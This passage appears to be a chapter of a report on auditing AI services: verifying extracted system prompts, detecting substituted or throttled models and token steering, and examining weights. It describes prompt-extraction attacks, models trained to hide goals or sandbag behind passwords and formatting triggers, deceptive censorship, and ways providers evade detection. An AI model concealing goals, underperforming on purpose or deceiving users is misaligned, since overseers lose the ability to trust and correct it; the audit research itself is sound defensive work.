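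Zheng and colleagues report 100% success in extracting prompts from 41 commercial models, but for most of these they had no real prompt to check the result against. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated answers, and answers to different kinds of request, had an average similarity of at least 0.7. Raising the threshold to 0.85 cuts the success rate to 46%. Only one model, Grok, gave what they judged to be the actual text. About 29% gave detailed rules, and 68% gave little more than a name and general principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Eleven models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

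Some of those models may have had no hidden prompt to reveal. The researchers accessed them through OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' APIs, and Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to its apps' prompts do not apply to its API. A model trained to be helpful and harmless will describe itself that way in every session, whatever its instructions. Consistent answers are therefore good evidence only for details that the model would be unlikely to produce without the prompt.

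Zheng and colleagues supported the consistency test with experiments on known prompts, where they found a correlation of 0.94 between agreement and accuracy. The prompts they recovered also scored 0.89 against the prompt xAI had published for Grok and 0.94 against a decompiled Claude Code prompt. A real prompt existed in those cases, but an outside auditor cannot assume that one does.

A model's denial that it has hidden instructions is weak evidence too. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models that each held a secret number refused all 160 direct requests for it, and some answered that they had no secret.

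### Verifying a recovered prompt

The auditor should begin with fresh sessions on several accounts, with memory and web search switched off, because a model with search can find someone else's leaked prompt and present it as its own. In July 2025 a user got Grok 4 Heavy to print a prompt, but Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search. The auditor should vary the form and language of the requests for the prompt and not mention the suspicion, since a model may go along with a leading question. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate whether each extracted prompt was correct, based on how well it matched the others. When its confidence was at least 90%, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time on most models.

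To help separate the prompt from the model's habits, the auditor can send the same requests to the same model through the API with no system prompt, and disregard any line that also appears there. As a second control, the auditor can give the API model a known prompt of similar length that includes an invented sponsor, and count how often the model drops, alters or adds a line when repeating it.

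Auditors need to compare wording line by line, because similarity scores can be high even when the meaning is reversed. In an example from Li and colleagues, the original instruction told an agent to open the user's calendar and summarise coming events. A version telling the agent to refuse to do so scored between 84 and 97 out of 100 on three common measures. A differently worded version with the right meaning scored 25 and 27 on two of them. An auditor's entire finding may depend on whether the instruction was "mention the sponsor" or "never mention the sponsor".

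Facts that the model could hardly have guessed are also evidence that a recovered prompt is real. The prompt reproduced in *System prompt exfiltration of Meta AI agent in WhatsApp* contains the date and the user's country, which an auditor could check by asking again from another country on another day. However, a correct date authenticates only the line it appears in. Specific rules are more useful. Li and colleagues wrote a prompt for a warehouse chatbot that forecasts demand only when fewer than ten units of a product remain, and their method recovered that number. A model making up a warehouse prompt would be unlikely to choose the same number, and anyone with access to the chatbot could test the rule by asking about products with nine and eleven units left.

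The auditor then has to check whether the product behaves as the text would make it behave. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test for this kind of comparison:

1. Put the same questions to the model several times under each of two prompts.
2. Convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, average the lists for each prompt, and measure how similar the two averages are.
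3. Shuffle the answers to each question between the two groups many times, and measure the similarity after each shuffle.
4. Conclude that the prompts differ if the real groups are less similar than at least 95% of the shuffled ones.

The test was right in 95% to 100% of cases. With Grok 4's published prompt and a version rewritten to favour conservative Christian views, it flagged all 37 altered cases and none of the 13 unaltered ones. To check a recovered prompt, the auditor would give it to the same model through the API and compare the answers with the app's.

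This comparison is almost too sensitive. Even typing errors in a prompt can produce a detectable difference, and apps and APIs often answer differently anyway. Finding no difference does not prove that two prompts are identical. A more informative test is to run the API model with and without the suspicious line, on questions where the line should matter, and see which version the app resembles. Even if the match is close, the app's behaviour may have another cause.

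The auditor should archive everything with its date, including failed attempts, and record the account, country, subscription plan and settings used. Dated copies let others see what changed. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compares successive Claude prompts using a public archive of extracted texts.

### Five copies that disagree on one line

Suppose an auditor opens five accounts with the shopping assistant and gets it to print its prompt once on each. All five copies contain the same 30 lines, including the correct date, the user's country and the name of a search tool. Three copies also contain the line "When asked about dishwashers, list Brand A first." The fourth has "Mention Brand A where relevant" instead, and the fifth has no such line.

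The missing line may be a copying error. If the model drops any given line 10% of the time in the control with a known prompt, a line that is in all five prompts will be missing from at least one copy 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The fourth copy may be a paraphrase. But the company may also be testing different prompts on different users, or may have changed the prompt between sessions.

To find out, the auditor repeats the extraction ten times on each account, alternating between accounts over the same few hours. Omissions scattered across all five accounts would suggest copying errors. If the fifth account never produces the line while the others nearly always do, that account is probably getting a different prompt. The auditor can then run the matched-pair dishwasher test on both kinds of account.

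| Evidence | What the auditor may claim |
|---|---|
| The first five copies | The assistant printed an instruction favouring Brand A in four of five sessions; its exact wording is uncertain |
| The line recurs on some accounts and never on another | Different users probably receive different instructions |
| Answers favour Brand A only on the accounts with the line | The instruction is probably in use and affects recommendations |
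| The company confirms the line, or it appears in the company's own files | The company's system contained the instruction |

When extracted prompts repeatedly differ from a known version in the same way, the difference can be informative. In March 2024, Zhang and colleagues extracted the prompt of Claude 3 Sonnet and compared it with a version made public earlier that month. The extracted text lacked three sentences and had one new one, and it was the same in several languages. They concluded that the extraction was plausibly correct and that Anthropic had updated the prompt in the meantime.

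### What a recovered prompt leaves out

Even a perfect copy of the hidden instructions covers only one part of the serving layer, and it doesn't show behaviour trained into the weights. Grok 4 readily printed a prompt that did not mention Musk at a time when it was searching for his opinions. Filters that remove documents before the model reads them, or rewrite its answers afterwards, give the model no text to repeat, and neither do steering vectors.

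A developer can also add instructions only for certain users, features or topics. If the service inserts an instruction when someone mentions a competitor, an auditor who opens a new chat and immediately asks for the prompt would miss it. Repeating the extraction partway through a realistic conversation about the suspected topic, and on each subscription plan, can reveal such instructions. In September 2026 Willison asked Claude about a rule that was missing from its published prompt. Claude described separate blocks of instructions for memory, web search, file creation and other features, which the service adds when those features are switched on. This evidence comes from the model itself, but Anthropic confirms that it uses unpublished versions of the prompt.

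### Published prompts, and whether to believe them

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) compared eight companies. Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their chatbots, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not publish them for their leading systems. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (April 2026), Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to publish its system prompts. He does not say why he leaves out xAI, so an auditor should check when xAI last updated its published prompts.

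The system prompts published by Anthropic and xAI have had gaps. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, the one it uses in some chats with web search turned off. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reports that in 2025 Anthropic also left out the instructions for Claude's tools, which became public only through a leak. xAI began publishing Grok's prompt after two unauthorised changes to it. In July 2025 it blamed a series of antisemitic posts partly on a line telling Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison could not find that line in the published history, and noted that xAI was updating the files by hand. The omission could have been careless, but anyone relying on the published prompt would have missed an instruction that xAI partly blamed for the posts.

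Companies have two main reasons to keep prompts confidential. A prompt can hold much of a product's value, especially for a small firm that runs someone else's model. A competitor who copies it can imitate the service at almost no cost. Prompts can also help attackers by revealing what the model refuses and which exceptions it allows. In Li and colleagues' tests on a chatbot, adding even the lowest-quality extracted prompts to a later attack raised its success rate by about 6.7 percentage points.

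The commercial reason for keeping a system prompt secret is stronger than the security one. Secrecy hinders auditors more than attackers, because an auditor making an accusation needs the exact wording, while an attacker can often use the rough summary that extraction already provides. A company could publish its rules on sponsors, sources and competitors while withholding the technical details of its tools. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model, which they give to the regulator and need not make public.

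An outsider can show that a published prompt is wrong by extracting a different one, but cannot currently prove that a published prompt is the one in use. A trusted execution environment could help, because this sealed area of a processor can sign a statement about the code it is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a system in which a public program wraps around a company's private agent, applies a known safety filter, and returns each answer with a signature that the user can check. A similar program could insert the published prompt, but the private agent could still add its own instructions, so the signature would have to cover everything the model reads.

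*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a mathematical proof about the company's code would not show that the live service runs that code. Leading companies do not yet offer hardware-protected processing for their main models. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any such processing, and Google sells it as a cloud service but does not offer it for Gemini's answers.

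## Detecting silent downgrades and substituted models

A company can publish its real system prompt and still run a different model from the one it advertises. Customers who pay for a large model may get a smaller one, the same model with less time to reason, or another company's model under a new name. Any of these can save the provider money, and customers can rarely detect them from a single fluent answer.

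Asking a model to identify itself cannot by itself establish which model is running. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked four open-weight models about their identity. The models could name their family and developer, but were right about their size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time. The system prompt "You are LLaMA" made other companies' models much less likely to give their real names. Auditors therefore compare models' outputs rather than rely on their self-identification.

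### The two-sample test

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned the comparison into a statistical test. The auditor needs a trusted reference, such as downloaded weights running on their own computer.

1. Send the same prompts, several times each, to the suspected service and to the reference, with the same settings.
2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. Average the counts for pairs from the reference, pairs from the service, and mixed pairs.
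3. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the mixed one. The result is the distance between the two sets.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the sets differ.

Suppose two answers from the reference model agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service agree at 14, and one answer from each agree at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal, so the distance would be close to zero.

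With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory) and watermarking (adjusting word choice so that the text can be traced). It always detected a swap between unrelated models, but detected a swap between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. One company's version of a small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test does not identify the cause, which could be a cheaper model, a watermark or a mistake in the settings.

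### When only some answers come from another model

A provider can evade this test by substituting only some of the answers. The distance is a squared difference between averages, so if a share ε of the answers comes from another model, the distance is ε² times what it would be if all of them did. Substituting 20% of the answers therefore produces only 4% of the full distance. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20% of answers from a quantized Llama model into those of the original, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider.

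Honest providers running the same model also give different answers. Cai and colleagues turned off random word choice and sent 100 questions to several services, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the same models. A test sensitive enough to detect a small substitution may therefore flag a provider that merely uses different software.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with both problems by looking for individual answers that do not fit. The auditor runs the claimed model's weights and calculates how improbable each returned answer is under that model. The score is

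z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

where the surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. The method then finds the single temperature, a setting that controls how random the word choice is, that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero overall. This removes most of the effect of honest differences in settings. Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than simulated honest services would produce, the auditor flags the service.

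On 26 services that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% of answers substituted, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test had no power, nor did a rank test, which *DiFR* (2025) describes as comparing each answer with about 100 reference answers. The table gives Mei and colleagues' detection rates for services claiming to run Qwen3.8-27B, using 200 requests like those of ordinary users.

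| Model substituted | 5% of answers | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another company's model | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The previous release is the hardest substitute to detect, and a developer always has it available. Doubling the number of requests did not help detect the version from the developer's own platform. An alarm does not prove substitution, because one service that openly adds its own system prompt set off the alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

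This method requires the claimed model's weights. IRIS, a system described in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), needs only text output. It requests random digits or coin flips, because each model's answers are biased in characteristic ways. It first collects answers from a trusted source of the claimed model and from likely substitutes, then calculates how many requests the audit will need. For pairs of models that were distinguishable enough, it detected 30% substitution 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. If it already had samples from the substitute, it could also estimate the substituted share to within four percentage points. The number of requests needed is roughly inversely proportional to that share.

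A provider could recognise requests for random digits and send them to the real model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin also cite work showing that developers can train a weaker model to imitate the fingerprint of a stronger one. In a chat app, the auditor may have even less information. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes identifying models from the reasoning summaries that some services display.

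### What audits of resellers found

The best evidence of real substitution comes from resellers, because auditors can compare the models they sell with those on the developer's official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, often in countries the developers do not serve. The study tested eight models on each of three services with a tool that identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed this identification check. On two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model.

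The researchers also tested their methods on services they set up themselves. The identification tool missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest services. The two-sample test missed 18.7% and wrongly flagged 4.7%. The identification tool's errors are therefore unlikely to explain 11 failures out of 24. The researchers warn, however, that a mismatch does not establish the operator's intent.

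A model can pass an identity check and still perform poorly. The tool recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash as genuine on all three services, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions averaged about 37% there, compared with 84% through Google's API.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited ten gateways, services that offer many companies' models through one connection. On one of them, a classifier recognised only 13% of the answers sold as GPT-5, compared with 97% of those from the official API. They also recorded several other signals:

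- Some APIs attach a code to each answer that usually changes when the underlying model does. Official GPT-4o returned one code during the test conversations, while one gateway returned four.
- A service can reuse its earlier processing of a long conversation, but loses that saving if it switches models. The official API reused 49% of the input tokens and the same gateway 4%.
- Different models run at different speeds, so large swings in response time may mean that several models are answering.

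These signals can support a finding but cannot establish one, because response times also depend on network traffic and server load, and a dishonest provider can fake identifiers. The gateway with four codes also often forgot facts from earlier in the conversation, and the classifier recognised only 62% of its GPT-4o answers. Together these results make a much stronger case, although cutting off old parts of the conversation could explain the forgetting.

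### Tracking the developer's own service

All these audits used the developer's API as the trusted reference. If the developer is the suspect, the auditor needs a different one. This can be the published weights for an open-weight model, but for a closed model it is often the same service at an earlier date.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues request one token at a time and record the probability that the API reports for it. Comparing average values over time can reveal a single step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The method only works on APIs that report probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI's API reported them in March 2025, but Anthropic's did not.

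Where they are missing, an auditor can look for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) do in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. A small change in the model shifts these probabilities, so the auditor sees a different mix of first tokens. Both methods only detect that something changed. The change might be an improvement, and neither method will reveal a downgrade that was in place from the first day.

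Canary tasks can show whether the model got worse. The auditor first measures how often the model solves a set of problems, then gives it problems from that set every day. Suppose the model solves 70% of them at launch. By the formula used for the dishwashers, confirming a fall to 60% takes about 356 attempts before the change and 356 after it. At 50 attempts a day, each period lasts just over a week. The auditor should choose the comparison periods in advance, because running a new significance test every day at the 5% level would produce a false alarm about every 20 days.

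The tasks need to be hard enough to tell the models apart. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, so Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compared the two models directly. The models scored almost the same on graduate-level science questions (44.6% and 42.9%) but very differently on competition mathematics (14.4% and 3.3%). The tasks should also be private, with details that change daily, because a provider can recognise published test questions and send them to the full model.

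Canary tasks can also detect throttling, where the same model gets less time to reason. Most identity tests are not designed for this. Zhang, Zhang and Qin exclude it, arguing that a gateway paid by the token gains nothing from shorter reasoning. However, a developer that sells flat-rate subscriptions does gain from it.

### Finding a rare downgrade

Everyday tasks won't reveal a downgrade that affects only a few kinds of request. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards affected 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, an auditor would need to send about 10,000 random requests (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9997) for a 95% chance of getting at least one affected answer, and still wouldn't know which answer it was. If the full model fails 30% of the tasks anyway, a failure doesn't indicate interference.

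The auditor therefore has to compare success rates, which takes far more requests. The last column of the table uses assumed success rates of 70% for the full model and 50% for the weakened one.

| Share of requests affected | Requests for a 95% chance of meeting one | Requests per group to confirm the lower success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 9,984 | about 900 million |
| 3% | 99 | about 92,000 |
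| 30% | 9 | 962 |
| 100% | 1 | 93 |

An auditor can move down the table by choosing tasks that are more likely to be affected. Anthropic expected the effect to fall mostly on fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all requests, about 30% of their requests would have been affected. If they were heavy users and sent 1%, the share would have been about 3%. An auditor could confirm the effect with hundreds or thousands of tasks that resemble these organisations' work, such as building systems to train large language models. Unrelated tasks, such as questions about recipes, would not reveal it however many the auditor sent.

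The auditor still has to know that the full model would have solved 70%. The best reference is the same model with the safeguard off, but the developer controls access to that. Without it, the auditor can write pairs of tasks that need the same programming, one described as training a language model and the other as forecasting the weather, and give both to the suspected model and several others. If only the suspected model does much worse on the language-model version, the service probably handles tasks differently depending on how they are described.

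This design fails if the filter responds to the code instead of the description, because the filter may then catch both versions. A gap could also come from the model's training rather than a filter. Auditors can study that possibility better if they have the weights.

### Composer 2 and its concealed ancestor

Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. The launch post did not mention that Cursor had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer posting as Fynn noticed an identifier referring to Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's API responses, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

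Cursor soon confirmed it. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said about a quarter of the computing power used to build the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports. Cofounder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and promised clearer information about future models. Cursor later described the training in a paper, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

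Moonshot confirmed in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor had access to the model through an authorised partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. But a user on Cursor's forum, in the thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, pointed out that Kimi's licence requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the Kimi K2.5 name prominently.

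Even if Composer 2 writes excellent code, the omission would matter to a customer whose rules restrict Chinese models. But it does not show that Cursor meant to mislead anyone.

The discovery depended on an identifier that Cursor could have removed. A two-sample test would not have revealed the link without it, because Composer 2 should differ from Kimi K2.5 after so much further training. The auditor needs a provenance test, which checks whether one model is derived from another. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite one from 2025 by Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena.

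A simple provenance test measures the distance from the suspected model to its possible ancestor and to a set of unrelated models. Gao and colleagues found that models of the same family usually wrote more similar text than models of the same size did. Suppose the test compared Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5 and 19 other models. If all 20 were equally likely to be the closest match, Kimi K2.5 would have a 5% chance of coming first by luck. They may not be equally likely, since two models can resemble each other because they learned from the same data or because one learned from the other's answers. The test is therefore more useful for suggesting an ancestor to ask the company about than for proving descent.

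### Steering while the model writes

A developer can also bias answers without replacing the model or adding an instruction. Before each token, the model calculates a probability for every candidate, and the serving software can change those probabilities before it picks one. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, calls the undisclosed commercial use of this "Probability Placement". If P(w) is the model's own probability for the token w, the service chooses with probability proportional to

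P(w) × exp(λ × s(w))

where s(w) is a bonus for favoured tokens and λ is its strength. Suppose an assistant is about to name a dishwasher and gives Brand A a 20% chance. A bonus that doubles Brand A's weight raises its chance to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. The other brands still appear, and there is no hidden text to extract. The strength can also depend on what the service knows about the user, so a new account that an auditor has opened might get no steering at all.

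Camargo proves that the answers alone cannot show whether a bias comes from steering or from the weights. Let P(w) be the probability that the original model gives token w, and Q(w) the probability that a differently trained model would give it. If the service sets λ × s(w) to ln(Q(w) ÷ P(w)), then P(w) cancels out and the steered model produces exactly Q(w). This works as long as the original model gives nonzero probability to every token that the other model might choose. An auditor then cannot tell the two systems apart by asking more questions, because they give every answer with the same probability.

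The paper contains no experiments and no evidence that any company sells influence this way. However, watermarking already changes token probabilities in commercial systems, and the steering vectors that Anthropic listed for Fable 5 also act during generation.

Camargo's proof concerns the source of a bias, and an auditor can still detect the bias itself. The matched-pair dishwasher test would find a rise from 20% to 33% whatever caused it. For an open-weight model, the auditor can also run the published weights without the company's serving software. If the local copy is neutral and the service favours Brand A, the bias probably comes from the serving layer, though the cause could be a hidden prompt rather than steering. Gao and colleagues were able to detect watermarks, which suggests that such comparisons can reveal quite subtle changes.

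To check which closed model is running, an outsider would need the developer's help, for example a signed statement from a trusted execution environment. Cai and colleagues found that running a small Llama model in one reduced tokens per second by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, so the slowdown is a weak reason for a developer to refuse. To rule out steering, the statement would have to cover the code that selects each token as well as the weights.

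## Examining the weights

An auditor with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's serving layer. They can choose every word the model receives, read its activations, and retrain it to see what changes. Anyone who can afford the hardware can do this with an open-weight model, but few can afford it for the largest models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 671 gigabytes even at one byte each. When Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested three leading open-weight models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, they left out every method that required loading the models onto their own processors.

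With a closed model, only a body with the legal power to demand the weights can examine them against the developer's wishes. That body then has to check that it received the right weights.

### Checking that the supplied weights are the deployed ones

A developer ordered to hand over its weights could supply a clean earlier version with a matching fingerprint. Investigators can reduce this risk by copying the weights themselves from the servers that run the model for customers.

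If they cannot, they have to compare behaviour, using the tests for substituted models, with the supplied weights as the reference and the live service as the model being tested. A small difference can be lost in the normal variation between genuine copies. General questions also seldom involve the suspected behaviour. Suppose the supplied model differs from the deployed one only in its answers about dishwashers, which come up in one prompt in a thousand. The two-sample test averages over prompts, so it would measure only a thousandth of the distance it would find on dishwasher prompts alone.

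Investigators should therefore ask both the live service and the supplied weights about the suspected subject. If the service favours Brand A by ten percentage points and the weights do not, about 300 answers per version of the prompt will usually reveal the bias in the service but not in the weights. Either the developer supplied different weights or the bias comes from the serving layer, and the developer has to explain which. Answers that customers or auditors saved before the demand are particularly useful, because the developer can no longer change them.

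The demand should also cover steering vectors and small fine-tuned add-ons, like those Anthropic listed for Claude Fable 5, because they can be stored outside the main file.

### Reading activations and retraining the model

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, 8,192 of them in Llama 3.3 70B. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the list x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

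x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is that feature's strength. Training makes the sum match x as closely as possible while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest, usually with a language model's help. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an auditing agent used interpretability tools to find signs that a test model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

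A linear probe tests for one thing the auditor has chosen in advance. It calculates a score, w·x + b, and training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high for one kind of example and low for another. Casademunt and colleagues trained their probe on pairs of examples in which the model stated the same fact, for instance that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but the user had asked for accurate information in one and false information in the other.

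Probes can look much better than they are. In a space of d dimensions, a flat boundary can split d + 1 points in every possible way unless some of them line up. With thousands of numbers per example, a probe can therefore fit meaningless labels perfectly. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports that probes for politically sensitive questions reached 100% accuracy, and so did probes trained on shuffled labels. On a category of question left out of training, the probes trained on real labels scored 91% to 100%, while those trained on shuffled labels fell to chance. An auditor should ask for a test on a left-out category before believing any probe.

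Comparing a model with its base version can reveal what later training added. Many developers of open-weight models publish the base model, the version from before it was trained as an assistant. The auditor runs the same text through both and studies how the activations differ. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which an agent with access to such differences identified the subject of narrow fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. The comparison will miss anything the developer put into the base model's training data.

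If there is no base version, the auditor can compare two unrelated models with a crosscoder, which builds one dictionary of features for both. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the dictionary for features that only one of the models could use. Most of the features in that part did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method for a first screening.

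Further training can reveal an ability that a model has but does not show. The auditor trains the model on one or a few correct answers. If its performance then improves more than so few examples could explain, the model probably already had the ability.

### The blind auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a goal that researchers had trained a model to pursue and conceal. The goal was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues, who ran the test, taught the model about dozens of supposed flaws, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. The model then wrote answers to fit what it had learned about reward models, even when this made the answers worse for the user.

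Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the goal, and the team with only black-box access did not. Because the successful teams had both, the result does not show how well they would have done with the weights alone. Anthropic later gave automated agents the same challenge and found that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to solving it. Outsiders who download an open-weight model seldom get its training data, so they would probably do worse than the three teams.

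A single agent solved the challenge in only 13% of runs, partly because agents fixated on their early ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and trained it more effectively to conceal its goal. In the original model, 1.2% of invented user messages and 11.4% of plain-text completions revealed something about the flaws. Both rates were close to zero in the replica.

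The replica's activations were more revealing. A publicly available sparse autoencoder, trained on the ordinary Llama model, had a feature that was active where the replica exploited a flaw, for example by adding a country's population in brackets or recommending a film. It was also active on the documents that had taught the replica about the flaws. In the ordinary model, however, the feature responds mostly to technical and scientific text, so an auditor who read its usual label would probably have overlooked it. The researchers did not run a new game to test this. In AuditBench, too, tools that read activations did worse than the best black-box tools.

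### Deliberate underperformance

A model's hidden refusal can look like a genuine mistake. To study this problem, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had a red team prepare five models and a blue team try to identify which were performing worse than they could.

Two of the five models were deceptive. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, unless a secret password appeared. Oak did the same, but only on hacking challenges and only when the description of its tools had the usual indentation. The other three models were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms.

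The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and train probes, then another 80 in which it could also retrain the models. The table shows the probability the team assigned to each model underperforming.

| Model | Truth | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
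| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

To classify a model correctly, the team had to put the probability that it was underperforming at 90% or more if it was, and at 50% or less if it was honest. The team classified one of five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. These thresholds probably encouraged the team to exaggerate its confidence, but they do not explain why it concluded after the first phase that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

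Retraining on a single correct answer worked best, raising Cedar's scores on several tasks. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges, but a later analysis found that it raised scores there by about 35 percentage points. Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and an honest reference model gained 10 points on reasoning puzzles. Most of the models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way, so they could copy a winning game from one example.

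The other methods separated the models less well:

- Deception probes gave Cedar raised scores on many tasks, correctly, but the team did not trust them enough to act on them. They also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and failed on Oak.
- Reading transcripts produced many false alarms. Yew was only a copy of the honest reference model with extra layers that did nothing, yet the team found its mistakes suspicious.
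- Changing the prompt often improved the honest models as much as Cedar.
- Adding random noise to the weights, which the researchers tried after the game, raised the best accuracy by an average of 9% on tasks where a model was underperforming and 4% where it was not. The overlap was too large to identify a culprit.
- Sparse autoencoders, also tried afterwards, showed features related to errors and refusals in Cedar and Oak. But the strongest feature in the ordinary Llama model also concerned refusal, so this could have led to another false accusation.

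The single-answer method suits the case of the shop owner whose program for moving customer records keeps failing. If the weights are available, the auditor trains one copy of the model on a correct migration program and another on an equally difficult program that has nothing to do with competitors. The auditor then tests each copy on new tasks of the kind it was trained on, and repeats the experiment with other companies' models. A large gain that appears only in the suspect model, and only on migration tasks, would be good evidence that the model already had the ability and was withholding it.

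The auditor still has to choose the right subject. Training Cedar on one science answer raised its score on hacking challenges by 17 points, because Cedar underperformed on nearly everything. Training Oak on other subjects did not improve its hacking. A developer that wanted to hinder only one kind of customer would build a model more like Oak.

An audit is much easier if the model has not learned to conceal what it is doing. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a person working with an automated agent identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, without wrongly flagging either of two harmless models.

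### Censored models as real cases

Researchers built the models in these games, so the games may not reflect what a company would build. Chinese open-weight models are a real example of developers choosing to withhold information. Their makers train them to avoid or distort subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Chinese regulations require AI services to filter content. The companies therefore had limited freedom, but the behaviour is still deliberate. A model deceives users when it presents the government's position as a neutral answer, but not when it openly refuses to discuss the subject.

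Most of the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model took the deceptive form. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored, excluding any that at least one of three American models treated as unsafe. In 97.3% of cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China. It openly refused in only 2.7%, so an auditor who counted only refusals would have missed almost all of the censorship.

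That mistake is becoming more serious. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) examined nine open-weight models from five laboratories. In one model family, refusals fell to zero over three generations while slanted answers rose to the maximum on the study's scale.

#### Recovering what the models withhold

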